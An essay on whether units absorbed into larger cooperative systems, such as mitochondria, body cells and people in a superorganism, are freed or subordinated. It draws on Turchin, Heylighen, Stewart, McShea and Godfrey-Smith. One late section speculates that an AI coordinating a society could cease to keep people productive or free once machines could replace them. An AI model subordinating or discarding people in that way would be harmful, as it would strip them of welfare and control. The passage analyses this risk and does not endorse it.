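# Integration as subordination: the fate of units absorbed into larger cooperative systems

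## What integration, autonomy and subordination mean here

Living things have repeatedly combined into larger living things. Bacteria settled inside other cells and became mitochondria, which make most of a cell's usable energy. Single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some solitary insects gave rise to colonies. Some evolutionary thinkers see this history as a long trend towards cooperation on larger scales, and they expect humanity to take part in the next step. If evolution keeps joining small units into larger cooperative ones, is that good for the units?

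Evolution may not have a general tendency to integrate organisms into larger units. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha cites an estimate that multicellular life arose at least sixteen separate times, which suggests such a tendency. But he also points out that bacteria and similar simple cells remain the most abundant organisms on Earth, and that the vast majority of their lineages never joined anything larger.

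An *absorbed unit* is an entity whose lineage once lived and reproduced independently and now exists as part of a larger system. *Subordination* means that the larger system controls a unit's reproduction, survival or behaviour for the system's own ends. A unit can be subordinate whether or not it gains from this, just as a conscript is subordinate whether well fed or starving.

### The Principia Cybernetica Project

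The question came up early and unusually directly in the Principia Cybernetica Project, an international attempt to build a complete philosophy out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist, conceived the project and founded it in 1989 with Cliff Joslyn, a systems theorist and software engineer. Francis Heylighen, a physicist and cognitive scientist, joined them in the spring of 1990. Turchin was forced to emigrate from the Soviet Union in 1977 because of his political activity and anti-totalitarian views, according to the *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project* on the group's website, the Principia Cybernetica Web. Heylighen describes the project on his biographical page, *Francis Heylighen*, as "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death.

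Turchin and Joslyn announced their positions in October 1989 in *The Cybernetic Manifesto*. They meant it to be provocative, and it set off a heated argument on the mailing list where Joslyn posted it. They predicted a world society with a world government and, beyond that, "human super-beings", groups of people who would link their nervous systems directly. These predictions raised the question of what would happen to the people inside. Turchin and Joslyn held that integration was an evolutionary necessity and that freedom was "the essence of life", and they called the conflict between the two the basic contradiction in humanity's constructive evolution. They thought it could be solved because cells had already solved it in forming bodies, but a large part of the dispute is over whether cells did.

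### Control and selection

The project's central concept was Turchin's *metasystem transition*, the step in which several systems come together under a new level of control. *The Metasystem Transition*, a page that Turchin and Joslyn wrote in 1993, contains the fullest definition. Take a system S of any kind and make some number of copies of it, perhaps with variations. Unite the copies in a new system S′, and add a mechanism that controls the behaviour and production of the copies. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S, and its creation is a metasystem transition. Turchin and Joslyn also gave a shorthand for cases in which nobody knows the exact structure of the parts. If A is the highest activity in the old system and A′ the highest in the new one, then

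control of A = A′.

A mechanical calculator carries out arithmetic, and in a computer a program controls which arithmetical operations the hardware carries out. The move from calculator to computer counts as a metasystem transition, as does the formation of an army from conscripts or an animal from cells.

Turchin (1991), in *Integration and differentiation*, used "integration" for the uniting of systems under a common control that emerges as they unite. The concept therefore implies that the parts lose some freedom. Joslyn (1992), in *Freedom and Constraint in a Metasystem Transition*, wrote that the metasystem's control "decreases the freedom of the subsystems", though perhaps not entirely, while the system as a whole may become freer and more adaptable. At one extreme he placed an isolated gas at equilibrium, where pressure and temperature stay fixed while the molecules move with the greatest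 possible disorder, so all the freedom lies with the parts. At the other he placed a machine, whose structure forces every part along a set path. When Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin later wrote that a metasystem transition increases "the overall freedom and adaptivity of the system", they were describing the whole, and their claim can be true even if every part has less room to act than before.

Biologists mostly work with a different idea, the *evolutionary transition in individuality*, in which formerly independent reproducers become parts of a new individual on which selection acts as a whole. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* did much to found the field, observed that after many such changes the old units "can replicate only as part of a larger whole". Okasha prefers this criterion to the book's other one, a change in how organisms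 store and transmit information. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, defines such a transition as a change in the level of the hierarchy at which natural selection operates.

Selection can act on wholes only if they differ in ways that affect their survival and reproduction, and if their offspring inherit those differences. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, hold that once these conditions are met and the transition is complete, fitness belongs to the whole and no longer to the lower-level units. Cooperation alone does not bring a group to this point. Okasha warns against assuming that every cooperative group is partway through such a transition, since intermediate levels of cooperation may be stable.

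Metasystem transitions and evolutionary transitions in individuality overlap a good deal. *Biological Evolution*, another page of the project's website, lists the origin of complex cells and of multicellular organisms among the metasystem transitions and refers readers to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry for the details. But the test for a metasystem transition is about control, while the test for a transition in individuality is about selection and reproduction. An army easily passes the first test but fails the second, because conscripts have children of their own and armies do not produce new armies that inherit their traits. The project also lists the origin of sex, which Okasha excludes from his list because no higher-level unit forms out of free-living ones. Cases that pass the second test but fail the first are harder to find, partly because Turchin and Joslyn used "control" so broadly.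 On their account, control in the earliest multicellular organisms amounted to holding the cells together.

A state can control its citizens closely even though states do not reproduce, so biological findings about how selection reshapes the parts of a new evolutionary individual do not automatically apply to citizens. If human society is not an evolutionary individual, that does not mean the people in it are free.

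### Relatives and strangers

The evolutionary biologist David Queller divided transitions in individuality into two kinds. *Fraternal* transitions unite relatives. The standard example is the animal body, which begins as one cell whose descendants stay together. *Egalitarian* transitions unite unrelated partners, as when an ancestral host cell took in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. *Metasystem Transitions in Biology* (Sharov 1998) makes much the same distinction between metasystem transitions, calling the two kinds homogeneous and heterogeneous, respectively.

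Kinship matters because it changes what a unit gives up when it stops reproducing. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, explains this with Hamilton's rule, the standard condition under which selection favours help to relatives. For a helper that rears siblings instead of its own offspring, the rule is

*b* × *r*(sib) > *c* × *r*(off),

where *b* is the number of extra siblings that survive through the help, *c* is the number of offspring that the helper forgoes, and the two *r* terms measure its genetic relatedness to siblings and to offspring. Among the cells of a young body, which are all copies of one founder, both relatednesses equal 1 and the rule shrinks to *b* > *c*. A cell that gives up its own descendants then loses nothing in genetic terms, provided its help yields more copies elsewhere.

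This arithmetic doesn't apply to a bacterium and its host, because the host's offspring do not carry the bacterium's genes by descent. Something else has to align their interests, such as the bacterium reproducing only when the host cell does. "Egalitarian" here means that each partner keeps a stake in reproduction, and doesn't imply that they have equal power. In *Symbiosis as a Metasystem Transition*, also from 1998, Sharov noted that relations between unlike partners are asymmetric from the beginning. A union of humans and machines, if one ever formed, would fall on the egalitarian side of the division.

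A *superorganism* is a society integrated closely enough to count as a single organism. In *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, Heylighen called it an "organism of organisms" and gave ant nests and beehives as the agreed examples. Some biologists use the word more strictly. *Multicellularity in animals* applies it only to insect colonies whose members cannot live any other way and whose workers are sterile. Human society does not meet that standard, and Heylighen did not claim it did. He thought people were far more independent than ants or cells, and compared society to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live alone or together.

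*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of papers on the proposal that society is, or may become, a level of organisation that "may dominate the individual humans within it". An *AI-led superorganism* is a hypothetical society of humans and machines in which AI makes the main coordinating decisions.

### Four senses of autonomy

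People who argue about absorption often agree that the parts lose autonomy but mean different things by "autonomy". In the literature on selection, it usually means *independent reproduction*. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* uses the word in this sense when it describes replicators that "forfeit their autonomy" when they become parts of a new individual.

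A second sense is *exit*, the ability to leave the larger system and go on living. Wilmsen and Kost distinguish exit from reproduction using the examples of a mule, which can live on its own but founds no lineage, and a virus, which founds lineages but can do nothing outside a host.

*Self-direction* is how far a unit's own workings, rather than signals or force from the larger system, determine what it does. Joslyn's "freedom of the subsystems" falls under this term. A worker ant that cannot reproduce may still have much self-direction while she forages.

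The remaining sense of autonomy is *a welfare of one's own*, which a thing has if its life can go well or badly for it, apart from how the system fares. This stretches the ordinary meaning of autonomy, but it belongs on the list because losing independence harms a unit only if the unit has a welfare of its own, and neither definition of a transition mentions welfare.

Three cases show how far the senses can separate.

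A mitochondrion divides only inside a cell and cannot survive outside one. According to *Endosymbiosis* (2022), most of the proteins encoded by its own genes have to fit together with parts encoded by genes in the cell's nucleus. The cell regulates much of the mitochondrion's activity, and there is no good reason to think the mitochondrion has a welfare.

A liver cell can divide, but its descendants die when the body does, and outside the body it survives only if a laboratory supplies what the body provided. Hormones and nerves regulate much of what it does. Its condition matters to the animal, which can feel ill, but not to the cell itself.

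A laying hen can still produce chicks, though on a modern farm people decide whether she does and with which cock. She could live outside the farm for a time, at considerable risk from foxes and hunger. Within her enclosure she walks and pecks as she likes. Because she can suffer, she has a welfare that may fall while the farm's output rises.

The hen also differs from the other cases because she has not gone through a transition in individuality. A farm is not an organism, and breeders still select among birds. She is subordinate nonetheless. The mitochondrion has gone through a complete transition and lost nearly everything on the list that it ever had, but it is doubtful that it could ever mind the loss. The biological cases with the most thorough loss of independence are therefore poor evidence about harm. People are much closer to the hen in the capacity to mind what happens to them,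 which matters most for harm.

### The positions in dispute

Turchin, Heylighen and the evolutionary theorist John Stewart hold that integration can free the members of the larger system. Heylighen argued in *The superorganism: a totalitarian collective?* (2000) that a global superorganism would not suppress individual freedom or diversity.

The opposing view, that integration subordinates the members of the larger system, draws on two ideas. One is *de-Darwinization*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's term for a part's loss of the capacity to evolve on its own. The other is the *complexity drain*, the biologist Daniel McShea's term for the loss of internal parts in lower-level units as the higher-level individual evolves.

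McShea is also a leading proponent of the view that human societies do not fit the pattern. As Carmel and colleagues summarise him, people have not gone through a transition in individuality, are not going through one now and are unlikely to do so soon.

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that humans and AI could become a single individual if offspring came to inherit the human-AI interactions that affect fitness.

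## The case that integration frees its members

### Joining by choice

Turchin and Joslyn thought the integration of people had begun long ago, with language. In their manifesto on the Principia Cybernetica Web, they compared language to an animal's nervous system, because both carry messages between parts and build a model of the world that the parts share. They predicted that a world society and super-beings would carry the same process further.

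Turchin and Joslyn had two reasons for thinking that people would stay free inside a super-being. One was that a super-being would need their creativity. Before humans, they argued, novelty came from genetic mutation, and older creations had to be destroyed to make room for newer ones. Now ideas vary and compete inside human brains, so a system that suppressed individual creativity would cut off its own supply of improvements. They gave totalitarianism as an example of this dead end. They also expected super-beings to make their members immortal, since on this view the death of a creative mind is a pure loss.

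The other reason is an analogy with the body. An animal's cells keep metabolizing and dividing, and the animal depends on these activities to live. Turchin and Joslyn considered free creative action the corresponding function of a human being, and concluded that a super-being would have to preserve it. The analogy works better for metabolism than for division, because the body largely controls a liver cell's division and the cell leaves no lasting descendants. If free will survived in a super-being only to the extent that division does in a liver cell, the super-being would largely control how people used it.

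Turchin and Joslyn wrote that integration "can only be free", and they expected only a part of humanity, probably a small part, to choose it. Everyone else would live on as "human plankton", much as single-celled organisms have lived on alongside animals. But they also predicted that unintegrated humanity would be unable to compete and that the integrated part would ultimately control the universe. The choice would therefore not be very comfortable, since anyone who refused to join would live in a universe controlled by those who had. Turchin and Joslyn did not discuss whether a member could later leave.

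The computer scientist Joseph Goguen was their most outspoken critic on the mailing list in 1989. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Criticisms of Principia Cybernetica* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 1993), he saw the talk of "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as a sign of a dangerous, totalitarian ideology. Turchin and Joslyn answered that human freedom was essential to their philosophy and that they meant the words mainly in an abstract, technical sense. They added that a metasystem transition increases the system's freedom.

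The point about technical language has some merit, since "control" can describe what a thermostat does to a room without implying oppression. But a forecast of world government uses "government" in its ordinary sense. The added freedom also belongs to the system as a whole, whereas Goguen was worried about the people in it.

Goguen also objected to the project's search for consensus, arguing that all opinions have value and nobody should privilege one viewpoint. Heylighen and Joslyn admitted that this was harder to answer. They said that new ideas arise when people with different opinions confront each other and try to agree, and that the project would impose nothing. But they held that a society needs a broad consensus on basic concepts to advance.

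### Stewart's managers

Turchin and Joslyn said that integration must preserve freedom but did not explain what would make it do so. In *Evolution's Arrow*, Stewart (2000) proposed a mechanism. He argued that evolution moves towards cooperation on ever larger scales. Cooperation linked molecules about a millionth of a metre apart in early cells, and it now links people up to 12 million metres apart. The larger group wins because it can divide up work and has more power over its surroundings.

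Stewart calls this progress only in the evolutionary sense that organisms get better at surviving and competing, which may or may not improve their lives. Nation states have replaced tribes over most of the planet, but he says members of tribal societies arguably had happier and more meaningful lives.

If cooperation is so beneficial, it is puzzling that most animals do so little of it. The obstacle is the *free rider*, who enjoys the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Suppose ten villagers can each spend a day digging an irrigation ditch. Each digger gives up 1 unit of grain and adds 3 units to the harvest, which all ten share equally. If everyone digs, each villager receives 3 units and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2. But a villager who stays at home while the other nine dig receives 2.7 and gives up nothing. Whatever the others do, digging adds only 0.3 units to the digger's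 own share, so ten self-interested villagers will not dig the ditch.

Biologists know of ways around the problem, but Stewart thinks they are too weak to explain cells, bodies or nations. Kinship favours helping a sibling only if the sibling gains at least twice what the helper loses, and helping a first cousin only if the cousin gains at least eight times what the helper loses. Much worthwhile cooperation doesn't meet these thresholds.

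Animals can also trade favours. Young vampire bats fail to find blood about one night in three, and successful bats regurgitate some for hungry ones that have fed them before. This works because the bats live together for a long time and recognise one another, whereas a cheat in a large market can move on to strangers.

Both methods succeed when cooperators receive the benefits of their cooperation, and fail when those benefits go to others. Stewart concludes that any general solution must make individuals bear the effects, good and bad, of what they do to others. An individual can then be as selfish as it likes, because it helps itself by helping others, and nobody has to sacrifice themselves for the group. This is the most attractive part of his theory and the main reason to count him among those who think integration can free its members.

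An ordinary member of a group cannot bring this about. Rewarding cooperators and punishing cheats takes time and resources, so a member who does it falls behind those who don't. Stewart therefore introduces a *manager*, which has enough power over the group to take resources from it and to punish without risk to itself. In the village, a ruler can make digging the better choice by imposing a fine of more than 0.7 units on everyone who stays at home. A ruler who punishes theft and enforces agreements need not plan the economy, because specialists can then trade with each other and decide for themselves what to make.

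A manager need not be a separate individual. Stewart also describes *internal management*, in which nobody gives orders but every member carries the same controls, such as genes in the cells of an animal or strict moral beliefs in a tribe. The beliefs must still be strong enough to hold when a member can see that they would gain by cheating, and Stewart says that individuals "would have to be left with no choice". He adds that tribes run this way tend to punish new ideas as well as cheating. This is a problem for Turchin and Joslyn, who argued that the larger system's need for creativity would keep its members free.

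### Plunder first, cooperation later

According to Stewart, managers with this much power mostly don't use it to help the group at first. He says that the organisations that led to cells passed through a phase in which managers exploited them. In his similar account of human societies, armed bands moved from one settlement to the next after the invention of agriculture and took what they wanted. As the number of bands grew, plundering yielded less, and some found that they did better by taking over one community, defending it from rivals and living off it permanently. Such a band gained from anything that made the community more productive, including irrigation, fair courts and the punishment of thieves.

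His account of the first cells follows the same course. Molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, first used up the contents of self-sustaining mixtures of proteins and drifted on. Later they stayed and boosted the reactions that supplied them. This account reconstructs very ancient events and is much harder to check than the human story.

In both versions, the manager changes because it comes to depend on what it controls. Stewart compares its interest in the group to a farmer's interest in his crops and animals, and he writes that a farming community "would in turn be farmed by a band". Such an interest guarantees the group's members little. Suppose the ruler of the ten villagers keeps the fine and adds a flat levy of 1.9 units on everyone. The villagers owe the levy whether or not they dig, so digging still beats staying at home and the ditch still gets dug. Each villager keeps 0.1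 of the 2 units gained by cooperating. The ruler cannot take more than 2 units from each of them if the villagers can move somewhere that would leave them as well off as they were without the ditch. Otherwise, the ruler can take everything beyond what they need to stay alive and keep working.

So a manager can solve the problem of free riding without giving the members much of the gain, and how much they get depends partly on their ability to leave. But in Stewart's examples, successful management often depends on stopping members from leaving. Cells got the ancestors of mitochondria to cooperate partly by keeping them inside, and then took over most of their genes and the control of their reproduction. Stewart, who presents the evolution of cooperation as progress, sums up the result: mitochondria "have been enslaved and lobotomised".

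Stewart recognises that dependence on the group is not enough to protect its members. He thinks much of their protection comes from competition between groups. When there were many small kingdoms, a king who exploited his people heavily risked conquest by a better-run neighbour. As societies grew larger and fewer, this pressure weakened, and rulers could overtax their subjects for a long time without being conquered. The subjects could still revolt, but revolts tend to put new rulers in the same position, with the same incentives.

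He concludes that rulers must themselves be controlled. Elections are one such control, but he considers existing democracies inadequate and wants institutions that make a government's interests coincide with those of the whole society. His case for optimism about humanity therefore rests much more on political design than on what evolution has already done.

In *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, Stewart (2019) takes up two objections to the idea that evolution has a direction. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the most complex organisms would become more complex over time even if selection did not favour complexity, because life began about as simple as it could be and had little room to become simpler. The philosopher Karl Popper warned against projecting a historical pattern into the future without knowing what causes it.

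Stewart replies that he can name the cause of the trend toward cooperation, unlike the trend toward complexity, and that the cause is management. But he also says that immediate selection will not take life on Earth any further toward cooperation, and that people will have to take the next step intentionally. So even if his trend is real, it is no reason to expect a good outcome unless people make that effort.

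### Heylighen's superorganism

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, describes a world society with no ruler at its centre. He calls it *autopoietic*, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela for a system whose processes produce its own components. In society, people and their tools produce more people and tools. He applies the term strictly only to society as a whole, because countries and companies bring in too much from outside to qualify. Societies rarely reproduce, but he still considers them alive, since a person without children is alive too.

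He then looks for society's organs. Mines and farms take in raw materials, refineries digest them, roads and pipelines move them, and sewers carry off the waste. Reporters and researchers act as the senses of its nervous system, while governments, voters and markets make the decisions. The market is his favourite example of how a society can have control, in his sense of the word, with nobody in charge. When a good becomes scarce, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the price falls again.

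In the model, development comes from two processes that reinforce each other. *Differentiation* is the growing division of labour, and *integration* is the growing dependence that follows, since a specialist needs others to supply everything else. As technology improves, goods and messages also travel with less *friction*, Heylighen's word for anything that slows them down or wastes effort.

In March 2000, he used these ideas on the Principia Cybernetica Web to answer the charge that a superorganism would be totalitarian. He argued that differentiation gives people more kinds of education and work to choose from, and that reduced friction makes it easier to travel, speak and buy. He saw the superorganism as mostly an extrapolation of existing trends, which he thought were towards more freedom and democracy.

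These are real gains in self-direction, but members lose the ability to leave. A person who can choose among a thousand careers may be unable to feed herself outside society. Heylighen accepts this. He wrote in 2007 that most individuals already depend wholly on society for food, water, energy and shelter, and that the few tribes that still live apart do so largely because the rest of the world protects their niche. He doesn't think much is lost, because people outside society spend their lives struggling to survive, and he considers the dropout's freedom mostly an illusion. A superorganism could tolerate hermits and monasteries as long as they did no harm, but few people would want to live that way.

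Heylighen compares the rules of a large society to a traffic code. It makes no difference whether everyone drives on the left or the right, but if each driver chose separately, nobody could drive safely. Restricting each driver gives all of them more freedom to travel. The example suits rules where everyone gains from having some rule and hardly anyone minds which, but it does not extend to rules that benefit some people at the expense of others, such as the ruler's levy on the villagers.

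He also argued that integration mainly restrains the powerful. As organisations come to depend on each other, each finds it harder to dominate the rest, and a would-be Stalin or robber baron has less room to act. This holds if the dependence is roughly equal. In a town with one large employer, the company and its workers need each other, but the company can usually replace a worker more easily than the worker can find another job. By Heylighen's own account, integration also restrains more than dictators, because global integration requires countries to harmonise their rules. A government that can no longer set its own rules may have been setting them on behalf of its voters.

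Heylighen said the Soviet Union was nothing like the system he had in mind, because it lacked feedback. Planners sent orders down and took little notice of what happened next, and they could not work out how many left shoes the population needed. The resulting inefficiency contributed to the country's collapse. This explains why one oppressive system worked badly, but it does not show that a system that works well must be free. A government that knew in detail what its citizens bought, said and planned would have excellent feedback, and could use it to oppress them more effectively.

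### Does an efficient system need free members?

Heylighen's most ambitious argument is that a hive mind, a collective in which everyone thinks and does the same, would be inefficient as well as unpleasant. He supports this with the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. If the law shows that a superorganism does best when its members decide for themselves, people have little to fear from a superorganism that looks after only its own interests.

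The law concerns a regulator that tries to keep something steady. Let *D* be the number of different disturbances that can occur, *R* the number of different responses that the regulator can make, and *O* the number of different outcomes that remain after it has responded as well as it can. Assume that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

*O* ≥ *D* / *R*.

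Each response can produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance. With *R* responses, at most *R* disturbances can therefore end in the same outcome, and at most *R* × *O* disturbances can end in one of *O* outcomes. All *D* disturbances must end in one of these outcomes, so *O* is at least *D* divided by *R*.

Imagine a dial that should stay at zero. A disturbance pushes it up by a whole number from 0 to 99, and the regulator can push it back by 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. If the dial goes up by 47, the regulator pushes it back by 40 and leaves it at 7. It can always bring the dial to a number from 0 to 9, which makes 10 possible outcomes. With 100 possible disturbances and only 10 responses, it can't reduce the number of outcomes below 100 / 10 = 10. To bring the dial to zero every time, the regulator would need 100 responses.

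Ten workers who can each do only one thing could replace this regulator. One leaves the dial alone when it reads below 10, another pushes it back by 10 when it reads between 10 and 19, a third pushes it back by 20 when it reads between 20 and 29, and so on. Together they would have ten responses and control the dial exactly as well as the single regulator does. None of them makes a choice, and they don't need a supervisor, because each reacts to a fixed range of readings. The law is about the number of responses available to the whole system, whether one versatile member or ten rigid ones supply them.

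Part of Heylighen's argument still holds, because a collective whose members all do the same thing would cope badly with a varied world. If all ten workers could only push the dial back by 10, for example, the system would have one response and 100 outcomes. A superorganism therefore needs diversity among its members, but assigning people to fixed roles at birth would provide that diversity even if no member had any freedom.

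Heylighen could reply that versatile members are better still. Ten workers with ten responses each could act in up to ten billion combinations, and a system that faces unpredictable problems may need many of them. But members can have many responses without being free to choose among them. A soldier who has learned ten jobs adds variety to the army, but he hardly decides for himself if he does whichever job his officer orders.

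His longer 2007 paper also cites a law from the Finnish systems theorist Arvid Aulin, which holds roughly that an organisation needs more layers of command when its members are worse at regulating things on their own. This gives better support for autonomy. If people on the spot can judge a situation well, it is wasteful to send every decision up a chain of command. The value of their autonomy then depends on how well they judge compared with whatever else could make the decision.

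Heylighen's example of ants has a similar limit. A colony finds food more efficiently if some ants regularly stray from the trails laid by others, but it would benefit just as much if they strayed at random. Heylighen grants that people dislike being compared with insects, but he attributes this to the simplicity of insects rather than their social life, since a solitary cockroach is no freer than a termite.

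### Obstacles to integration

Five years before his reply on totalitarianism, Heylighen had given reasons to doubt that human society would integrate so smoothly. He did so in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995), written with Campbell, an American psychologist with a long interest in evolution. The paper took a position between Turchin, who saw society as a superorganism, and the control theorist William Powers, who denied that there was any control system above the individual.

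The case begins with the fact that similar things compete. Trees in a forest need the same light, so each grows taller to avoid the shade of its neighbours. They end up with no more light on average than before, and all of them are more likely to fall in a storm. Every tree would be better off in a shorter forest, but a tree that stayed short by itself would die. People in a society are also similar and want many of the same things.

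Selection also tends to improve individuals faster than groups. If each of ten members can behave in four ways, an individual has 4 possibilities to explore, while the group has more than a million (4¹⁰). By the time a group has found a good arrangement, its members may have found ways to exploit it.

Cells rarely get past these difficulties. Heylighen and Campbell quote the biologist Leo Buss's finding that although 17 of 23 major groups of single-celled organisms have produced multicellular forms, only three, the plants, fungi and animals, developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species.

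Insects solved the problem of competition within the colony by making most members sterile, so that workers could pass on their genes only by helping the queen. Humans never did this, so they still compete with the people they cooperate with, which in Heylighen and Campbell's view makes them deeply ambivalent about social life. Human groups stay together largely because of culture. People copy the majority around them, so members of a group come to share beliefs, and groups whose beliefs encourage cooperation tend to replace others. But cooperation inside a group usually comes with hostility to outsiders, which makes it harder to unite groups into larger ones.

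Heylighen and Campbell were sceptical of Turchin's prediction of a world government because competition can favour better organised groups, but a single world society would have no rivals. Stewart saw the same problem in the behaviour of rulers, who treat their subjects worse when they have few competitors.

Societies have other means of holding their members to common rules, but Heylighen and Campbell found a weakness in each. People who know each other can watch each other, but only in small groups. Religion can restrain people even when nobody is watching, but its rules lose their authority when different beliefs spread. Laws can cover a whole nation, but no state can afford a policeman for every citizen, and power tends to collect at the top of the bureaucracy. Markets adapt quickly, but they depend on trust and enforceable contracts and are prone to booms and crashes.

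In 1995 Heylighen and Campbell did not count the market as a full control system. They argued that its corrections are usually smaller than the changes that prompt them, and that it has no fixed target to return to. By 2007 Heylighen was describing the market as a control system that amplifies its corrections, and he used it as the model for how a superorganism could govern itself without anyone in charge. If the earlier view is right, some of that governing has to come from laws and officials, and Goguen's worry about who controls them applies again. Heylighen accepted in 2007 that markets need a government to correct them. He saw an advantage in this, because voters can replace a government that performs badly, but nobody can replace the global market.

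### From integration to a benign superintelligence

The prediction that a *superintelligence*, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, would treat people well goes beyond this trend. Turchin and Joslyn did not make that prediction in their manifesto, and their super-beings consist of people. The managers in Stewart's account of cooperation are molecules, genes, moral codes, rulers and governments. He also warns that evolutionary progress need not be progress in human terms, which counts against making the prediction from the trend alone.

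Heylighen expected people to connect ever more closely, perhaps through direct links to their brains, to a "global brain", an intelligent computer network that could learn, think, decide and act. He argued that global integration was likely, desirable and "inescapable". People are part of this global brain, because they supply much of its knowledge and help to steer it through their choices as consumers and voters. His reasons for expecting freedom apply to that combined system, and they do not show that a machine making decisions without people would be benign.

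Anyone drawing that conclusion from Stewart's theory would have to show that the machine was in the same position as his reformed plunderers. They began to look after their communities because they lived off them, and they kept doing so under pressure from rivals or from their own subjects. An AI that coordinated a society might depend on people in the same way while it needed their labour and knowledge. If other machines could supply both, it would have no such reason to keep people productive, let alone free. Heylighen's argument from efficiency has the same problem, because a system whose only goal is to control its surroundings benefits from human variety only while people can do something its machines cannot.

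## The case that integration subordinates its members

Turchin, Heylighen and Stewart argued that a larger system can leave its members free. The opposing case has four steps, starting with how natural selection affects members once they belong to a larger individual.

1. Once a group has become an evolutionary individual, selection acts on the group as a whole, so features that help the whole to survive and reproduce will spread.
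2. Parts that reproduce on their own account can damage the whole. Selection therefore favours wholes that stop them.
3. Parts that the whole feeds and protects no longer need many of their old abilities. Over the generations they lose these, including the ability to live outside.
4. The spread of cooperation therefore shows that wholes have succeeded. It does not show that their parts have done well.

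The conclusion depends on what evolutionary success measures. If a species of mouse spreads across a continent, biologists measure its success by counting the mice. Nobody could tell from that count whether a mouse's skin cells gained anything when their distant ancestors stopped living alone. The argument doesn't show that parts do badly either, so anyone who thinks that absorption harms them needs further evidence.

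McShea's *Three Trends in the History of Life* (2015) comes closest to stating the case outright. McShea argues that when a new whole forms, autonomy moves up from the parts to the whole. The whole can respond flexibly to varied surroundings, while its parts lose that flexibility and come to resemble machine components. He calls this *machinification* and thinks it benefits the whole because simple parts are reliable and need few resources, and because they are less able to pursue their own advantage and destroy the whole. But he describes his argument as "vague, hand-waving, and improbable-sounding", and he does not ask whether a part is worse off for becoming machine-like.

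Other biologists and philosophers each supply one premise for the case. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry observed that units that were once independent can no longer replicate alone. Godfrey-Smith described how a new individual limits evolution among its parts. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, writes that lower-level units give up much of their autonomy as their reproductive fates come to match that of the collective. These claims are about how organisms arise and do not by themselves imply anything about welfare.

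### Do the parts still have interests?

Biologists disagree about whether the parts of a fully integrated individual still have evolutionary interests of their own. Richard Michod thinks that fitness passes from the parts to the whole during a transition, until the parts have none left. Bourke thinks that the parts keep their fitness throughout, and that their elaborate cooperation is how they get copies of their genes into the next generation.

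The philosopher Birch, in *Social Revolution*, a review of Bourke's work, points out that Michod's and Bourke's approaches are different ways of dividing up the same evolutionary change. Michod's separates selection within groups from selection between groups, while Bourke's separates a behaviour's effects on the individual from its effects on relatives. The two seem to disagree about whether cells are the body's servants or its beneficiaries, but if biologists measure everything accurately, both always predict that evolution will go in the same direction.

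No measurement of how cells evolve could show that they "really" serve the body rather than their own genes. Whether the body controls its cells is a separate question, which biologists can answer by finding out what determines when a cell divides or dies.

### Body cells and germ cells

When a free-living single-celled organism divides, either daughter can found a line of descendants that lasts for millions of years. In an animal, only the *germ cells*, which give rise to eggs and sperm, can do this. The rest are *somatic cells*, or body cells, and their lines normally end by the time the animal dies. Many animals separate the two kinds early in embryonic development.

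Godfrey-Smith calls what happens to the body cells *de-Darwinization*. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how much the inherited differences among a population's members affect their reproduction. An animal's body reduces both the differences among its cells and the effect of those differences on reproduction. The cells all descend from one fertilised egg, so they start out with almost identical genes. Because only germ cells contribute to the next generation, a cell's long-term reproduction depends mostly on where in the body it ends up rather than on how well it survives and divides.

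Suppose that a mutation makes one liver cell divide twice as fast as its neighbours and that nothing stops it. By the time a neighbour's line has doubled ten times and contains 1,024 cells, the mutant's line contains more than a million. Neither line contributes cells to the animal's offspring, so the mutation cannot spread through the species even if it takes over the liver.

De-Darwinization is rarely complete. Birch (2012), in *Collective Action in the Fraternal Transitions*, allows that body cells and insect workers may still be Darwinian individuals "in a minimal sense", because cells still divide and most supposedly sterile workers can produce male offspring. The body also relies on evolution among some of its cells. During an infection, immune cells called B cells mutate the genes for their antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the pathogen multiply most. These improvements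 benefit the body but are lost when the animal dies.

It is less clear that germ cells became separate because this kept the other cells under control. Many organisms live as groups of cells without this separation. According to a biology textbook from Macmillan, most or all cells in simple multicellular organisms keep a full range of functions, including reproduction. Plants are far more complex, yet every cell in the growing tip that forms a flower could give rise to a new plant.

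The comparative study *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* found that organisms whose germ cells separate early have more cell types, a pattern that comes mainly from animals. Early separation may have allowed animals to become more complex by suppressing conflict, but it may also have helped by making development more flexible, and the study could not tell these explanations apart. It found no evidence that starting each generation from a single cell, which also reduces conflict, had allowed greater complexity.

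### Programmed cell death

An animal also controls whether its cells live. In *programmed cell death*, a cell destroys itself. The best-known form is *apoptosis*, in which enzymes inside the cell cut up its proteins and DNA. The cell then shrinks and breaks into small packages, which other cells digest. This process helps shape the human hand by removing the tissue between an embryo's fingers. John Sulston, Robert Horvitz and their colleagues traced the descent of every body cell in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. They found that a developing hermaphrodite worm produces 1,090 body cells, of which 131 die at predictable times.

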